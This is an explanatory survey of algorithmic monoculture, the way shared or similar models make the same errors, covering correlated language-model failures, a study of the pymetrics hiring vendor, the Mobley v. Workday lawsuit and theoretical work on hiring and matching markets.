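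Some differences between models do reduce shared errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected 38 models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well each pair's responses compressed together, to estimate how much structure they had in common. Pairs with less structure in common shared somewhat fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks, with an average correlation of −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. When models voted in groups of five, groups chosen for this kind of diversity gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. The gain is modest, but it suggests that buyers could look for models that behave differently instead of just buying from different companies.

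### Why pairs are not enough

Most of these studies compare models two at a time, but a systemic failure occurs when every decision-maker a person meets fails them. Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that with three or more models, the correlations between pairs don't determine how often all the models fail together.

Individual and pairwise error rates don't determine how often all deciders fail together. Suppose three deciders face four equally common types of case. In one arrangement, all three fail on the first type, and a different one fails alone on each of the other types. In a second arrangement, nobody fails on the first type, and a different pair fails on each of the others. In both, each decider is wrong on half of the cases and each pair is wrong together on a quarter, as if their errors were independent. But all three fail together on a quarter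 of the cases in the first arrangement and on none in the second.

Chen also counted joint failures directly. In June 2026, 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, attempted the same 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. If errors were independent, even one such problem would have been very unlikely, and a standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted a rate of only 2.1%. Because there were only 17 joint failures, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%. The gap between prediction and result grew as Chen added models, so studies that compare only pairs of models may understate the risk to someone who tries many institutions.

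### Hard cases or shared blind spots?

Two models may fail together simply because some cases are hard. Suppose each model gets 80% of questions right. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 4% of questions. But if half of the questions are so easy that neither model ever fails, and each model independently fails on 40% of the rest, both will fail on 8%. That is twice the rate independence predicts, even though the models' mistakes are unrelated among questions of the same difficulty.

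In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed both leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. (Garg worked on both papers.) They used a method from educational testing to estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty, then looked for agreement beyond what those estimates predict. Much of the apparent overlap disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

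But the method estimates how hard each question is from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, it will classify the affected questions as hard and find no remaining similarity between the models. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with 40 closely related models that predicted people's incomes. When the researchers analysed only these models, they seemed unrelated. Their similarity appeared only after the researchers added other kinds of models, whose different answers gave a broader measure of difficulty. The same happened with a set of models from OpenAI. The reanalysis therefore leaves open whether language models share blind spots or just tend to get the same hard questions wrong.

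Human answers are a partly independent check. One of the face datasets that Toups and colleagues studied includes labels from ten people for each photograph. The services were more likely to fail together on photographs the ten people disagreed about, but they also failed together on some that nearly all of them labelled the same way. Difficulty for humans therefore explains only part of the overlap.

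Toups and colleagues point out that a person whom everyone fails is harmed just as much whether or not their case is hard. But the difficulty of the case does affect whether going back to human judges would help. Their study of skin cancer is one of the few to compare models and people directly. Two models and two dermatologists judged 656 images of skin lesions, and biopsies supplied the right answers. The dermatologists' errors overlapped more than the models', so in this case replacing the models with people would have increased the overlap.

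However, the models' overlap varied more with skin tone. Both models failed on patients with the darkest skin 8.2 percentage points more often than they would have if their errors were independent, and on patients with the lightest skin 1.5 points less often. The dermatologists' overlap did not vary significantly with skin tone. The comparison covers only two models and two dermatologists, so it may not hold for other models or doctors.

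### From test questions to people

Switching institutions helps only if the second model corrects the first one's mistake. Benchmarks can show whether that is likely, but they can't show who gets hurt. Nobody loses a job when every model fails a mathematics problem, and a person whose voice command was misheard may be able to repeat it more clearly. Ten failures on a benchmark could also affect ten people once each or one person ten times.

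Multiple-choice tests can hide questions that no model can really answer, because when dozens of models guess from a short list, one will often be right by luck. When Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions in multiple-choice form, at least one model got each question right. Without the answer options, all the models failed the same 10 questions.

Kim and colleagues had 20 language models rate real résumés against real job descriptions. They simulated a market in which up to 20 firms with the same vacancy each interview the top quarter of applicants. If all 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews (0.75 to the power of 20). With a mixture of language models the figure was about 20%, and with one shared model it would be 75%. Using different models therefore prevented most, but far from all, of the exclusion that a single model would cause.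 Some of the 20% may deserve rejection everywhere because they don't suit the job, which a random ranking ignores.

Employers can also use the same model in different ways. Gorecki and Hardt, in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, tested 50 language models and found that they resemble one another, but that varying the prompt (the model's instructions) produces some diversity. A benchmark that gives every model the same prompt doesn't measure that diversity.

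Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tried to separate shared bias from shared good judgment. They gave ten models from different companies a job vacancy and two invented applicants, and asked which applicant to interview. In each pair, they varied one applicant's name and graduation date to suggest a different race, sex or age, and kept the qualifications the same. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the rival. Ten models choosing by independent coin tosses would exclude about 1% of applicants.

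The researchers tested each model before and after post-training, the stage at which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give useful answers. Exclusion rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. Most of this increase probably reflects better judgment, since the post-trained models gave more weight to qualifications and so agreed more about which applicant was stronger.

The post-trained models excluded 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones with the same qualifications, a gap that better judgment can't explain. All ten models favoured younger applicants, by between 1 and 13 percentage points, so an older applicant could not expect a second model to offset the bias of the first. The bias grew during post-training in eight of the ten. The researchers could examine intermediate versions of one model, Olmo, and traced the increase to the step in which a model learns from example answers.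 They suspect that the models share this bias partly because developers use the same public collections of examples, but they did not test this.

The ten models were fairly small and read lists of skills and past jobs instead of full résumés. Bone and colleagues also had every model compare an applicant with the same rival, so an applicant could be "excluded" by losing ten times to one stronger candidate. Real employers have different vacancies and applicant pools, as in the pymetrics data that Bommasani and colleagues obtained.

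## What happened to job applicants screened by one vendor?

For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani and colleagues obtained records of 4,197,168 job applications that 3,372,132 people submitted between December 2018 and December 2022. The applications were for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, and models built by pymetrics scored every application. The data agreement allowed pymetrics to remove confidential information from the study but not to edit or veto its findings.

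The study found that many of the models recommended Black applicants much less often than the most favoured group. It also found that more people were rejected from every position they applied for than would be expected if the models' decisions were unrelated.

### From games to a recommendation

Employers sent applicants to the pymetrics platform, where the applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed, altruism and planning ability. A model then turned each applicant's results into a score between 0 and 1. A score above 0.5 counted as "recommend" and a lower one as "do not recommend". Employers influenced their models mainly by choosing which current employees to train them on.

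Twelve of the games were the same for every position. Because pymetrics reused old results, someone who applied for three jobs in one spring might play the games once and have three models score the same session. This shared input would have made the verdicts more alike even if three unrelated companies had built the models. The study can't separate the effect of similar models from the effect of reused results.

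Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as a rejection. The average position drew 2,404 applications, too many for anyone to read, and earlier research suggests that employers rarely consider people whom a first-stage algorithm screens out. But the researchers could not see what employers did with the recommendations. They cite a study of smaller applicant pools in which people ranked in the bottom half still made the shortlist 18% to 31% of the time. If pymetrics' clients also shortlisted low-ranked applicants this often, their own study overstates how many people the models excluded. On the other hand, human recruiters still reviewed the recommended applicants and could reject them.

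### The four-fifths rule

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, has a standard test for whether a hiring procedure puts a group at a disadvantage. It starts with the impact ratio, which is the group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often:

impact ratio = s_g / s_top

Under the "four-fifths rule", a ratio below 0.8 is large enough to matter. The gap must also be statistically significant, which the researchers checked with this formula:

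z = (s_g − s_top) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n_g + 1/n_top))

Here n_g and n_top are the numbers of applicants in the two groups, and p is the selection rate of both groups combined. If z is at least 1.96 away from zero, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 5% of the time. A procedure that fails both parts of the test has an "adverse impact" on the group.

Taken together, the pymetrics models pass. They recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest ratio, between the rates for Black and white applicants, is 0.90. In the experiment by Kline and colleagues, employers contacted applicants with distinctively Black names about 92% as often as those with white names, so the models look much like ordinary employers on this measure.

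However, US guidelines apply the test to each job separately, and combining jobs can hide large gaps. In this invented example, two positions each attract 100 white and 100 Black applicants.

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position A | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Position B | 50 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 1.00 |
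| Both together | 110 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 0.91 |

If position A has a severe adverse impact on Black applicants and position B has one on white applicants, the combined figures can look acceptable. In the real data, only four positions had an adverse impact on white applicants, so gaps in opposite directions probably explain less of the difference between the combined figures and those for individual positions. Most of it seems to arise because the many positions with small gaps diluted the few with large ones.

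When the researchers tested each position that had at least 30 applicants of known race, they found the following.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.87% | 14.74% |
| Share of the group's applicants who tried at least one of them | 30.70% | 18.53% |
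| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the most favoured one | 11,513 | 29,320 |

These counts are fairly conservative. Anyone who tests hundreds of positions will find some significant gaps by chance, so the researchers used a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms to 5%. Without it, the number of positions with an adverse impact on Black applicants rises from 82 to 136.

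Black applicants sent 39,986 applications to these positions, and the models recommended 11,513 fewer of them than they would have at the most favoured group's rate, a gap of about 29 percentage points. Across all positions, the gap between Black and white applicants was about 6 points.

A tenth of the positions received a quarter of Black applicants' applications because many of those positions were popular. The test may also contribute, since some small positions may have had equally wide gaps that it could not confirm. If position A had only 10 applicants from each group and the vendor recommended six white and three Black applicants, the ratio would still be 0.50, but z would be only about 1.3 in size and the position would pass.

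Sex alone made little difference. The researchers found an adverse impact on women at 17 positions and on men at one. But they found an adverse impact on Black women at 8.5% of the positions tested, and those positions received 44% of Black women's applications. This comparison splits applicants into more groups, which tends to raise the most favoured group's rate and so makes a low ratio more likely.

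Pymetrics had tried to prevent such results. Its games contain no overt information about race, the company says it adjusts every model to remove bias, and outside researchers it funded confirmed that the seven models they inspected were built to avoid adverse impact. A model can pass a check for adverse impact during training and still fail it in use, perhaps because the people who apply for a job differ from those in the training data. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors test each position separately.

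Only 40.2% of applicants reported their race, partly because each employer decided whether pymetrics could ask. More than half of the 1,746 positions had too few applicants of known race to test for adverse impact on Black applicants, so the researchers think they undercounted the positions where this occurred, though applicants who reported their race may differ from those who did not.

Although many positions showed adverse impact, most of the Black applicants who applied to them encountered only one such position in the data. The 39,986 applications came from 36,921 Black applicants, or about 1.1 each.

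### Rejected for every position

To find out whether the models kept rejecting the same people, the researchers measured the share of applicants who were not recommended for any position they applied for. They compared this systemic rejection rate with the baseline of independence, which depends on the jobs each person applied for. Someone who applied for three positions that rejected 30%, 40% and 50% of applicants would have a baseline risk of 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 6%. Three strangers who each applied for one of those positions would have the same chance of all being rejected.

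The observed rate was above the baseline for every number of applications, by far too much to be chance. The table gives two rough baselines, one using the average rejection rate of 41.8% and the other a harsher rate of 50%.

| Positions applied for | People | Rejected for all of them | Expected at 41.8% rejection | Expected at 50% rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35,712 | 10% | 3.1% | 6.3% |
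| 10 | 522 | 4% | 0.02% | 0.1% |

The 4% for ten applications is the most striking result, because if rejections were independent, we would expect at most one of the 522 people to be rejected every time. But 4% is only about 21 people. The result for four applications is less striking but is based on about 3,600 systemic rejections.

Extra applications also helped less than they would have if the models' decisions were independent. Between the group with four applications and the group with ten, the risk of total rejection fell by about 14% with each additional application, rather than by half or more.

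Identical models can't account for much of this across employers. Although 142 pairs of employers shared at least one model, very few people applied to two employers that used the same one. Reuse of models within a single employer may matter more. Pymetrics used only 555 models for the 1,746 positions, so some people were probably screened twice by the same model at one company. Because the study counted positions rather than employers, those people would count as rejected for two positions even though the same model had produced both rejections.

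Applicants' behaviour could also have raised the rate. An applicant who gets a recommendation may be hired and stop looking, while one who keeps failing has reason to keep applying. People whom the models rated poorly from the start may therefore be overrepresented among those with ten applications.

The records also cover only jobs that pymetrics screened, and about 84% of applicants appear in them just once. An applicant "rejected for every position" may have found work through an employer that used different software or none.

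### The 108 companies

To test what happens without a common vendor, the researchers reanalysed the fictitious applications that Kline and colleagues had sent to 108 large American companies. Kline and colleagues rarely sent the same résumé twice, so the researchers treated applications as coming from one person if they shared a name and characteristics such as race, sex, age group, degree and club memberships, even if the home addresses differed. They counted an application as rejected if the employer did not get in touch.

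| Applications | Fictitious applicants | No contact from anyone, expected | No contact from anyone, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,105 | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| 4 | 318 | 33.3% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 124 | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| 15 | 375 | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| 20 | 218 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The observed rates stayed close to the baseline and did not differ significantly from it over the full range. Bommasani and colleagues therefore suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may be specific to screening by a single provider.

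The comparison is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because Kline and colleagues designed their résumés to be equally appealing apart from the traits under study. Employers had almost no differences in ability to agree about. Real applicants differ a great deal in ability, so independent employers would repeatedly reject some of them for good reasons, and the experiment can't show how often.

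This test would also miss the racial discrimination that Kline and colleagues found. At the contact rates in their experiment, about 7.3% of applicants with Black names and 5.6% of those with white names would hear back from none of ten applications. With equal numbers in each group, the overall rate is 6.5%, almost the same as the 6.4% expected if outcomes were independent. The overall rate can therefore closely match the baseline even when many employers share a prejudice.

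The samples differ in other ways too. The pymetrics records cover jobs around the world up to director level, while the 108-company sample covers only entry-level American jobs. The pymetrics models recommended more than half of applicants, whereas the 108 companies contacted about a quarter. Some of those companies probably also used screening algorithms from various vendors, so this compares one vendor with many separate hiring processes rather than software with people.

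### Applying more widely

Because the models always give the same answer for the same game results, the researchers could run a better test. They picked 1,000 applicants at random and asked pymetrics to score them with 495 models, including models for jobs they had never applied for. Changes in the company's systems left usable results for 939 applicants. The sample did not depend on who had kept applying, so it avoids the problem of unsuccessful people staying in the data longer.

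None of the 939 people was rejected by every model. The person with the fewest recommendations was still recommended by 52 models, about 11% of the total. But if this person had applied for ten positions that used different, randomly chosen models, the chance of being rejected for all ten would have been about one in three. With 25 applications, the chance of being rejected for all of them would still have been about 6%.

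Because nobody applies for 495 kinds of job, the researchers also ran a more realistic version of the analysis. They linked any two models that had scored at least one applicant in common, assuming that people who apply for one of the jobs might want the other. This gave the average applicant a set of 145 models, compared with 1.23 in reality. The researchers then drew models at random from each person's set and counted how many applicants were rejected by every model drawn for them.

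The systemic rejection rate first fell below 0.1% at 25 models, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent. The exact number is uncertain because 0.1% of 939 applicants is less than one person. But the simulation confirms that the models tended to reject the same people even when applicants' choices about when to stop applying played no part.

### Who deserved a recommendation?

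None of this shows that the models were wrong, because Bommasani and colleagues could not tell which applicants were suited to the jobs. The simulation rules out only the extreme possibility that some applicants' results were too poor to pass pymetrics' own screening anywhere.

This gap in the data matters less for the findings about race. Under US law, evidence of adverse impact can be enough to start an investigation, even without proof that the rejected applicants were qualified. But such evidence alone does not make the employer's conduct illegal, and the researchers could not determine whether a less discriminatory procedure would have met the same business need.

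The study also covers a single vendor with an unusual method, and the data end in 2022. Software that reads résumés, or a newer system built on a large language model, might produce more or less overlap. The study doesn't measure whether fewer people found work overall. Shared rankings don't necessarily mean that fewer did because, as Hedden and Raghavan point out, later firms choose from the candidates who remain.

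### *Mobley v. Workday*

The best-known legal challenge to a shared screening vendor is Derek Mobley's 2023 lawsuit against Workday, which supplies software to more than 11,500 organizations. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, Mobley alleges that Workday's recommendation system discriminates by race, age and disability. Four other plaintiffs, all over 40, say they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and were turned down almost every time without an interview.

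The court has not decided whether these allegations are true. So far it has ruled on who can be sued, under which laws, and whether applicants can sue together. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court rejected the argument that Workday is an employment agency, but found it plausible that the company acts as an agent of employers, who may have handed over some of the work of rejecting and advancing candidates.

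In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin allowed the age claim to go forward as a collective action, which other applicants over 40 could choose to join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the legal bar at that stage as low. The plaintiffs had to allege a unified policy, and the judge accepted that Workday's use of its system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants was such a policy.

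Lin expanded the case in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She let claims under California law proceed, along with a claim that the software uses signs such as gaps in employment to screen out people with disabilities. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the correct procedure for adding it. Workday says the claims are false and that its tools consider only job qualifications and don't make hiring decisions.

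The plaintiffs now want to represent wider classes of applicants in claims about race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed this and asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the filings. Workday argues that two companies built the three features at issue, using different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. If so, someone rejected by a hundred Workday customers may have faced many decision-makers.

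Workday also argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the people who joined the collective. Of the employers the plaintiffs describe, 112 had switched on one of the features and nearly 500 had not, and the plaintiffs report rejection or silence from both groups. Similar rejection rates in the two groups would be evidence against the software as the cause. But job applications usually end in rejection or silence anyway, as the 108 companies' replies illustrate, so we can learn little about the rates from these reports.

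A study like the one on pymetrics could help settle the point, but the plaintiffs have less information. Workday says that the data produced in the case do not include applicants' ages, and that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. Workday has also run its own tests for bias, but according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the court ruled in June 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects the data from those tests, so the company does not have to disclose them. Lin is due to hear arguments on both November filings on 9 March 2027.

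## Does a shared model exclude more people, or only different people?

In the pymetrics data, more applicants failed at every position they tried than would be expected if the results were independent, but this doesn't show that fewer people found work. If 90 firms each have one vacancy and 100 people want a job, ten people will go without, whether the firms share one ranking or each make their own. Hedden and Raghavan use this point to argue that monoculture changes who misses out, not how many. The point comes from *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023), which models a market of many firms and applicants.

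An applicant rejected by one firm can still be hired by another, even if every firm uses the same ranking. If the firms hire one after another, the runner-up at the first firm is the best remaining candidate at the second and gets that job. If they make their offers at the same time, they adjust the pass mark instead. When firms score applicants independently, each applicant has many chances at a high score, so firms need a high pass mark to avoid hiring too many people. A shared score gives each applicant only one chance, so firms lower the mark until they fill their vacancies.

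Pymetrics used a fixed pass mark of 0.5. With a fixed mark, more people go without a recommendation when firms share a model than when they use different ones (polyculture). But if every recommendation led to a job, polyculture would have to create extra jobs, and Hedden and Raghavan see no reason to expect that. They acknowledge that firms with the same ranking may compete for the same few candidates and fail to fill some posts.

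The argument also holds only if each person takes at most one job. Interviews are limited too, but one applicant can have twenty, which is why so many applicants in Kim and colleagues' simulation got none when the firms shared a model. Hedden and Raghavan accept that an interview can give practice and confidence, but think an interview is worth little to most people who don't get the job.

### Three candidates and two firms

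Hedden and Raghavan illustrate the argument with three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms that hire one person each. If the firms share an algorithm and we know nothing about it, all six possible rankings are equally likely. C is not hired in the two rankings that put C last.

If each firm has its own algorithm, there are 6 × 6 = 36 equally likely pairs of rankings. C misses out if both algorithms put C last, which happens in 4 of the 36, but C can also miss out in other ways.

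| Which algorithms rank C last? | Pairs of rankings | Pairs that leave C jobless |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 4 | 4 |
| Only the second firm's | 8 | 4 |
| Only the first firm's | 8 | 2 |
| Neither | 16 | 2 |
| Total | 36 | 12 |

C's chance of being left out is still one in three, or 12 in 36. In 10 of those 12 cases, at least one algorithm ranks C last. In the other two, both rank C second, but one ranks A first and the other ranks B first.

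### When a whole group goes without

The same reasoning applies to groups. With 100 candidates and 90 jobs, a shared algorithm shuts out a group of ten only if it ranks all ten at the bottom. One biased algorithm is more likely than 90 algorithms with the same bias, so polyculture looks safer. But separate algorithms can shut out a group that none of them ranks last. Suppose C and D are the only members of a group, and two firms rank four candidates like this:

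| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | A | C | D | B |
| Firm 2 | B | C | D | A |

Firm 1 hires A and firm 2 hires B, so neither C nor D gets a job. If both firms had used either one of these rankings, C would have got the second job.

Whether a shared algorithm or separate algorithms are more likely to shut out a group depends on what we know about the algorithms. If we know nothing about them, the risk is the same either way, and any particular group of ten has about one chance in 17 trillion of being the ten people left over. If we know that every available algorithm ranks some group of ten at the bottom, a shared algorithm is certain to shut out a group, while separate algorithms might be biased against different groups and so leave each group some jobs. If we know that no algorithm ranks a whole group at the bottom, a shared algorithm can't shut one out, but separate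 algorithms still can, as they did to C and D.

Hedden and Raghavan think none of these assumptions is obviously the most realistic. All ten language models that Bone and colleagues tested favoured younger applicants, which gives some reason to doubt that separate algorithms would have different biases.

Polyculture also doesn't guarantee that different people miss out each year. Suppose two firms each have one job to fill. One ranks the candidates A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A, so they hire A and C. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, they will hire A and C again, and B will still have no job. Under a shared algorithm, reversing the ranking would always give a job to the person who had been in last place.

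### Fair rankings, unequal results

Few real algorithms shut out an entire group. A more realistic risk is that a group gets less than its share of the jobs, which can happen even if every employer's ranking is fair. *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (Castera, Loiseau and Pradelski, 2025) studies markets in which different employers' scores agree more closely for one group than for another, as they could if, for example, a shared data set is more informative about one group. The paper shows that the total number of people left out stays the same, but the group whose scores agree more closely does worse.

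Suppose two employers together have jobs for half of all applicants, who belong to two equally large groups. Each employer makes offers to the same share of each group, so neither employer's ranking favours one group over the other.

| How the two employers score applicants | Share of each group getting an offer from a given employer | Group 1 left out | Group 2 left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently for both groups | 29% | 50% | 50% |
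| Independently for group 1, identically for group 2 | 38% | 38% | 62% |
| Identically for both groups | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the middle row, someone from group 1 still has a chance with the second employer after the first rejects them, but someone from group 2 doesn't. An auditor who checked each employer separately would find nothing wrong.

A shared bias can have the opposite effect. Kumar and Vishnoi (2025), in *Matchings Under Biased and Correlated Evaluations*, consider two institutions that both undervalue one group, multiplying its members' scores by a factor below 1. Suppose the factor is 0.8, the groups are equally large, everyone prefers the same institution, and the two institutions together have places for about half the candidates. If the institutions' scores are otherwise independent, about 39% of the undervalued group and 61% of the other group get a place. If both institutions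 give each candidate the same score, the figures are 44% and 56%.

Independent scoring does worse here because it gives everybody a second chance, and the undervalued group competes at the same disadvantage each time. The trend can reverse if the bias is so severe that the preferred institution admits nobody from the group. The comparison also assumes that separate evaluators are as biased as the shared one. Kline and colleagues found racial bias concentrated in a minority of companies, so applicants could escape some of it by applying elsewhere. They would lose that option if every company adopted the screening methods of the most biased ones.

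### Where nothing is rationed

The fixed-jobs argument works because rejecting one applicant leaves a job open for another. But a benefits office can pay everyone who qualifies. In the worked case, sharing a model raised the number of people refused everywhere from about two to 600, and nobody else gained from those refusals.

Diagnosis is similar, since missing one patient's tumour doesn't help a doctor find another's. If a patient seeks a second opinion from a hospital that uses the same model, the error may go uncorrected. But some medical decisions ration something, such as specialist appointments, and the argument about jobs applies to those.

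Hedden and Raghavan extend their argument to lending, because creditors have a roughly fixed amount to lend and borrowers can take on only so much debt. This seems right for a lender with a fixed sum and more good applicants than it can serve. It seems less convincing for one that approves everybody above a certain credit score and can raise more money when it finds more good borrowers. If all such lenders share a model that underrates the same people, those people may go without credit while nobody else borrows more.

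Courts have no quota of defendants to release either, though a full jail may pressure judges. But a bail defendant usually sees only one magistrate at the first hearing, so using one model in every courtroom wouldn't by itself cause more people to be wrongly jailed at that stage. The harm would come later if a judge reviewing the decision relied on the same score, or if the defendant were arrested again. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to future work, and Peng and Garg note that not every field has a fixed number of places.

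### A better algorithm and worse hires

Even if the same number of people go without jobs, it matters whether firms hire the right people. Kleinberg and Raghavan model two firms that hire one person each, in random order. Each firm can use its own human evaluator or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking.

To illustrate their result, suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to any firm. Rankings follow the Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less likely with each pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. Each wrong pair divides a ranking's likelihood by 2 for a human evaluator and by 2.2 for the algorithm, which is therefore slightly more accurate.

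| | Each firm uses its own human | Both firms use the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a ranking puts the best candidate first | 57.1% | 60.2% |
| Chance that the best candidate gets no job | 11.6% | 12.4% |
| Average total value of the two hires (at most 3) | 2.483 | 2.478 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, yet when both use it, their hires are slightly worse than if both used human evaluators. If the algorithm wrongly puts the best candidate last, both firms miss that person. A human evaluator makes this mistake more often, but the other firm's evaluator may not repeat it.

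Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that under the Mallows model, however accurate the humans are, some more accurate algorithm will have this effect. Under other models, the result depends on two conditions. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top choice in each must be better on average than the second choice in the same ranking. Second, the firm that hires after the other must do better when the other firm uses a less accurate ranking.

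These conditions don't always hold. In the Plackett-Luce model, another standard model of ranking, an independent ranking is worth no more than a shared one of equal accuracy. In one simulation with 15 candidates, a firm even did better by using the same ranking as its competitor. The losses from sharing can also be small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples the loss is about 4%, and in another, with three firms, each firm's average result falls from 0.552 to 0.551. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the humans, sharing it improves the hires.

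### Many firms and a lucky score

Peng and Garg find a much larger effect when there are many firms. In their model, each firm's score for an applicant is the applicant's true value plus random error. Under polyculture the errors are independent, and an applicant gets a job if any firm's score beats the pass mark. As the number of firms grows, the firms together hire almost exactly the best applicants, even if each firm's scores are inaccurate. Under monoculture all firms use the same score, so adding firms doesn't improve the selection.

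Applicants may still prefer monoculture. Because a person who passes at one firm passes at all of them, everyone who gets a job gets their first choice. Some strong applicants are more likely to get their favourite job under monoculture, but also more likely to end up with nothing. Under polyculture, people who can afford to apply widely have a better chance of getting a job, while under monoculture extra applications don't improve anyone's chance. Peng and Garg cite figures from American college admissions, where students who sent at least 15 applications were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school.

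The advantage of polyculture depends on how often evaluators make very large errors. Suppose no score can be more than ten points too high. If each applicant receives hundreds of scores, nearly every applicant will have one that is almost ten points too high, so the differences between their best scores reflect merit. But if a few scores are far too high, a weak applicant who gets one will beat a strong applicant who doesn't. *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2024) proves that when huge errors are common enough, independent evaluation by many firms comes to resemble a lottery in which merit makes no difference.

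Both results assume that the firms' errors are independent. Hedden and Raghavan object that neither human judges nor algorithms err independently, and the evidence in earlier sections supports them. If GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini together are worth only about 1.2 independent forecasters, firms that each choose a different language model will gain much less from polyculture than in theory.

### How much can firms lose?

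Peng and Garg compare a market where every firm must use the same ranking with one where no firms share a ranking. In practice, a firm can look for good candidates whom its competitors' algorithm has missed. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2025) let firms choose their own ranking methods. They prove that when no firm would gain by switching methods, the firms' hires are worth at least half as much as they would be under the best possible combination of methods. (This is Robert Kleinberg, not Jon Kleinberg, who wrote the two-firm paper with Raghavan.)

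The proof compares the people firms hire with those they would hire under the best combination of methods. If other firms have already hired at least half of the second group, measured by value, the actual hires are worth at least half of the best result. Otherwise, more than half of that value is still available when the firms choose, and they could get at least that much on average by switching methods. Since no firm wants to switch, they must already be doing at least as well.

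Losses can come close to this limit. Suppose only two of a huge number of candidates are any good, and they are almost equally valuable. One method always ranks the better one first but orders everyone else at random. Another reliably puts both near the top, in random order. If all the firms use the first method, they will almost certainly miss the second good candidate. Yet no firm gains by switching, because switching would lower its chance of getting the best candidate.

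A guarantee of half the possible value is weak, though the losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's numerical examples are far smaller. The guarantee also requires that, for any two candidates, each method is at least as likely to put them in the right order as in the wrong one, wherever it ranks everyone else. A systematic bias against a group can break this condition. If the right order is only guaranteed to be 1 − δ times as likely as the wrong one, the best result can be up to 1 + 1/(1 − δ)² times as valuable as the actual one, or about 2.6 times when δ = 0.2. With no limit on the bias, the possible loss grows with the number of firms. The guarantee also covers only the total value of the people hired, so it does not protect any particular applicant.

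### Pooling the scores

Polyculture does well in these models because the firms together have more information, not because they disagree. Hedden and Raghavan therefore tested an "ensemble", a single shared algorithm that combines the scores all the firms would have given separately. In their simulations, the ensemble averaged the firms' scores. Each market had 1,000 candidates whose true values had a standard deviation of 1, and the firms' scores had errors with a standard deviation of 0.5.

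On average over 1,000 runs, the ensemble chose the best candidates, polyculture came a close second, and an ordinary shared algorithm was somewhat further behind. The order was the same whether firms hired one at a time or all at once. With 25 firms, averaging their scores reduces the standard deviation of the error from 0.5 to 0.1, and every firm benefits, whereas under polyculture each firm uses only its own score. Building a real ensemble might mean repeating every firm's work, and averaging wouldn't remove an error that all the firms shared.

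### People nobody tries

All these models evaluate the rankings at one moment, but employers also learn from the people they hire. If a shared algorithm underrates someone and no firm hires them, nobody finds out that the algorithm was wrong. Hedden and Raghavan consider this perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture.

They study it as a "bandit problem", named after slot machines, in which people repeatedly choose between options and see only the result of the option they chose. In the simplest version, everyone picks whichever of two options has the better record so far. If the better option has bad luck early on, people may abandon it for good. Under monoculture everyone sees the same record, while under polyculture there are several groups and each sees only its own.

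Suppose that, given what everyone knows at the start, a group has a 20% chance of settling on the worse option. Under monoculture, society then has a 20% chance of never learning which option is better. With three separate groups, an observer who could see all their records would be misled in the long run only if all three settled on the worse option, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. Hedden and Raghavan prove that over a long enough period, monoculture is always more likely to fail in this way, and their simulations of 1,000 choices show the same pattern.

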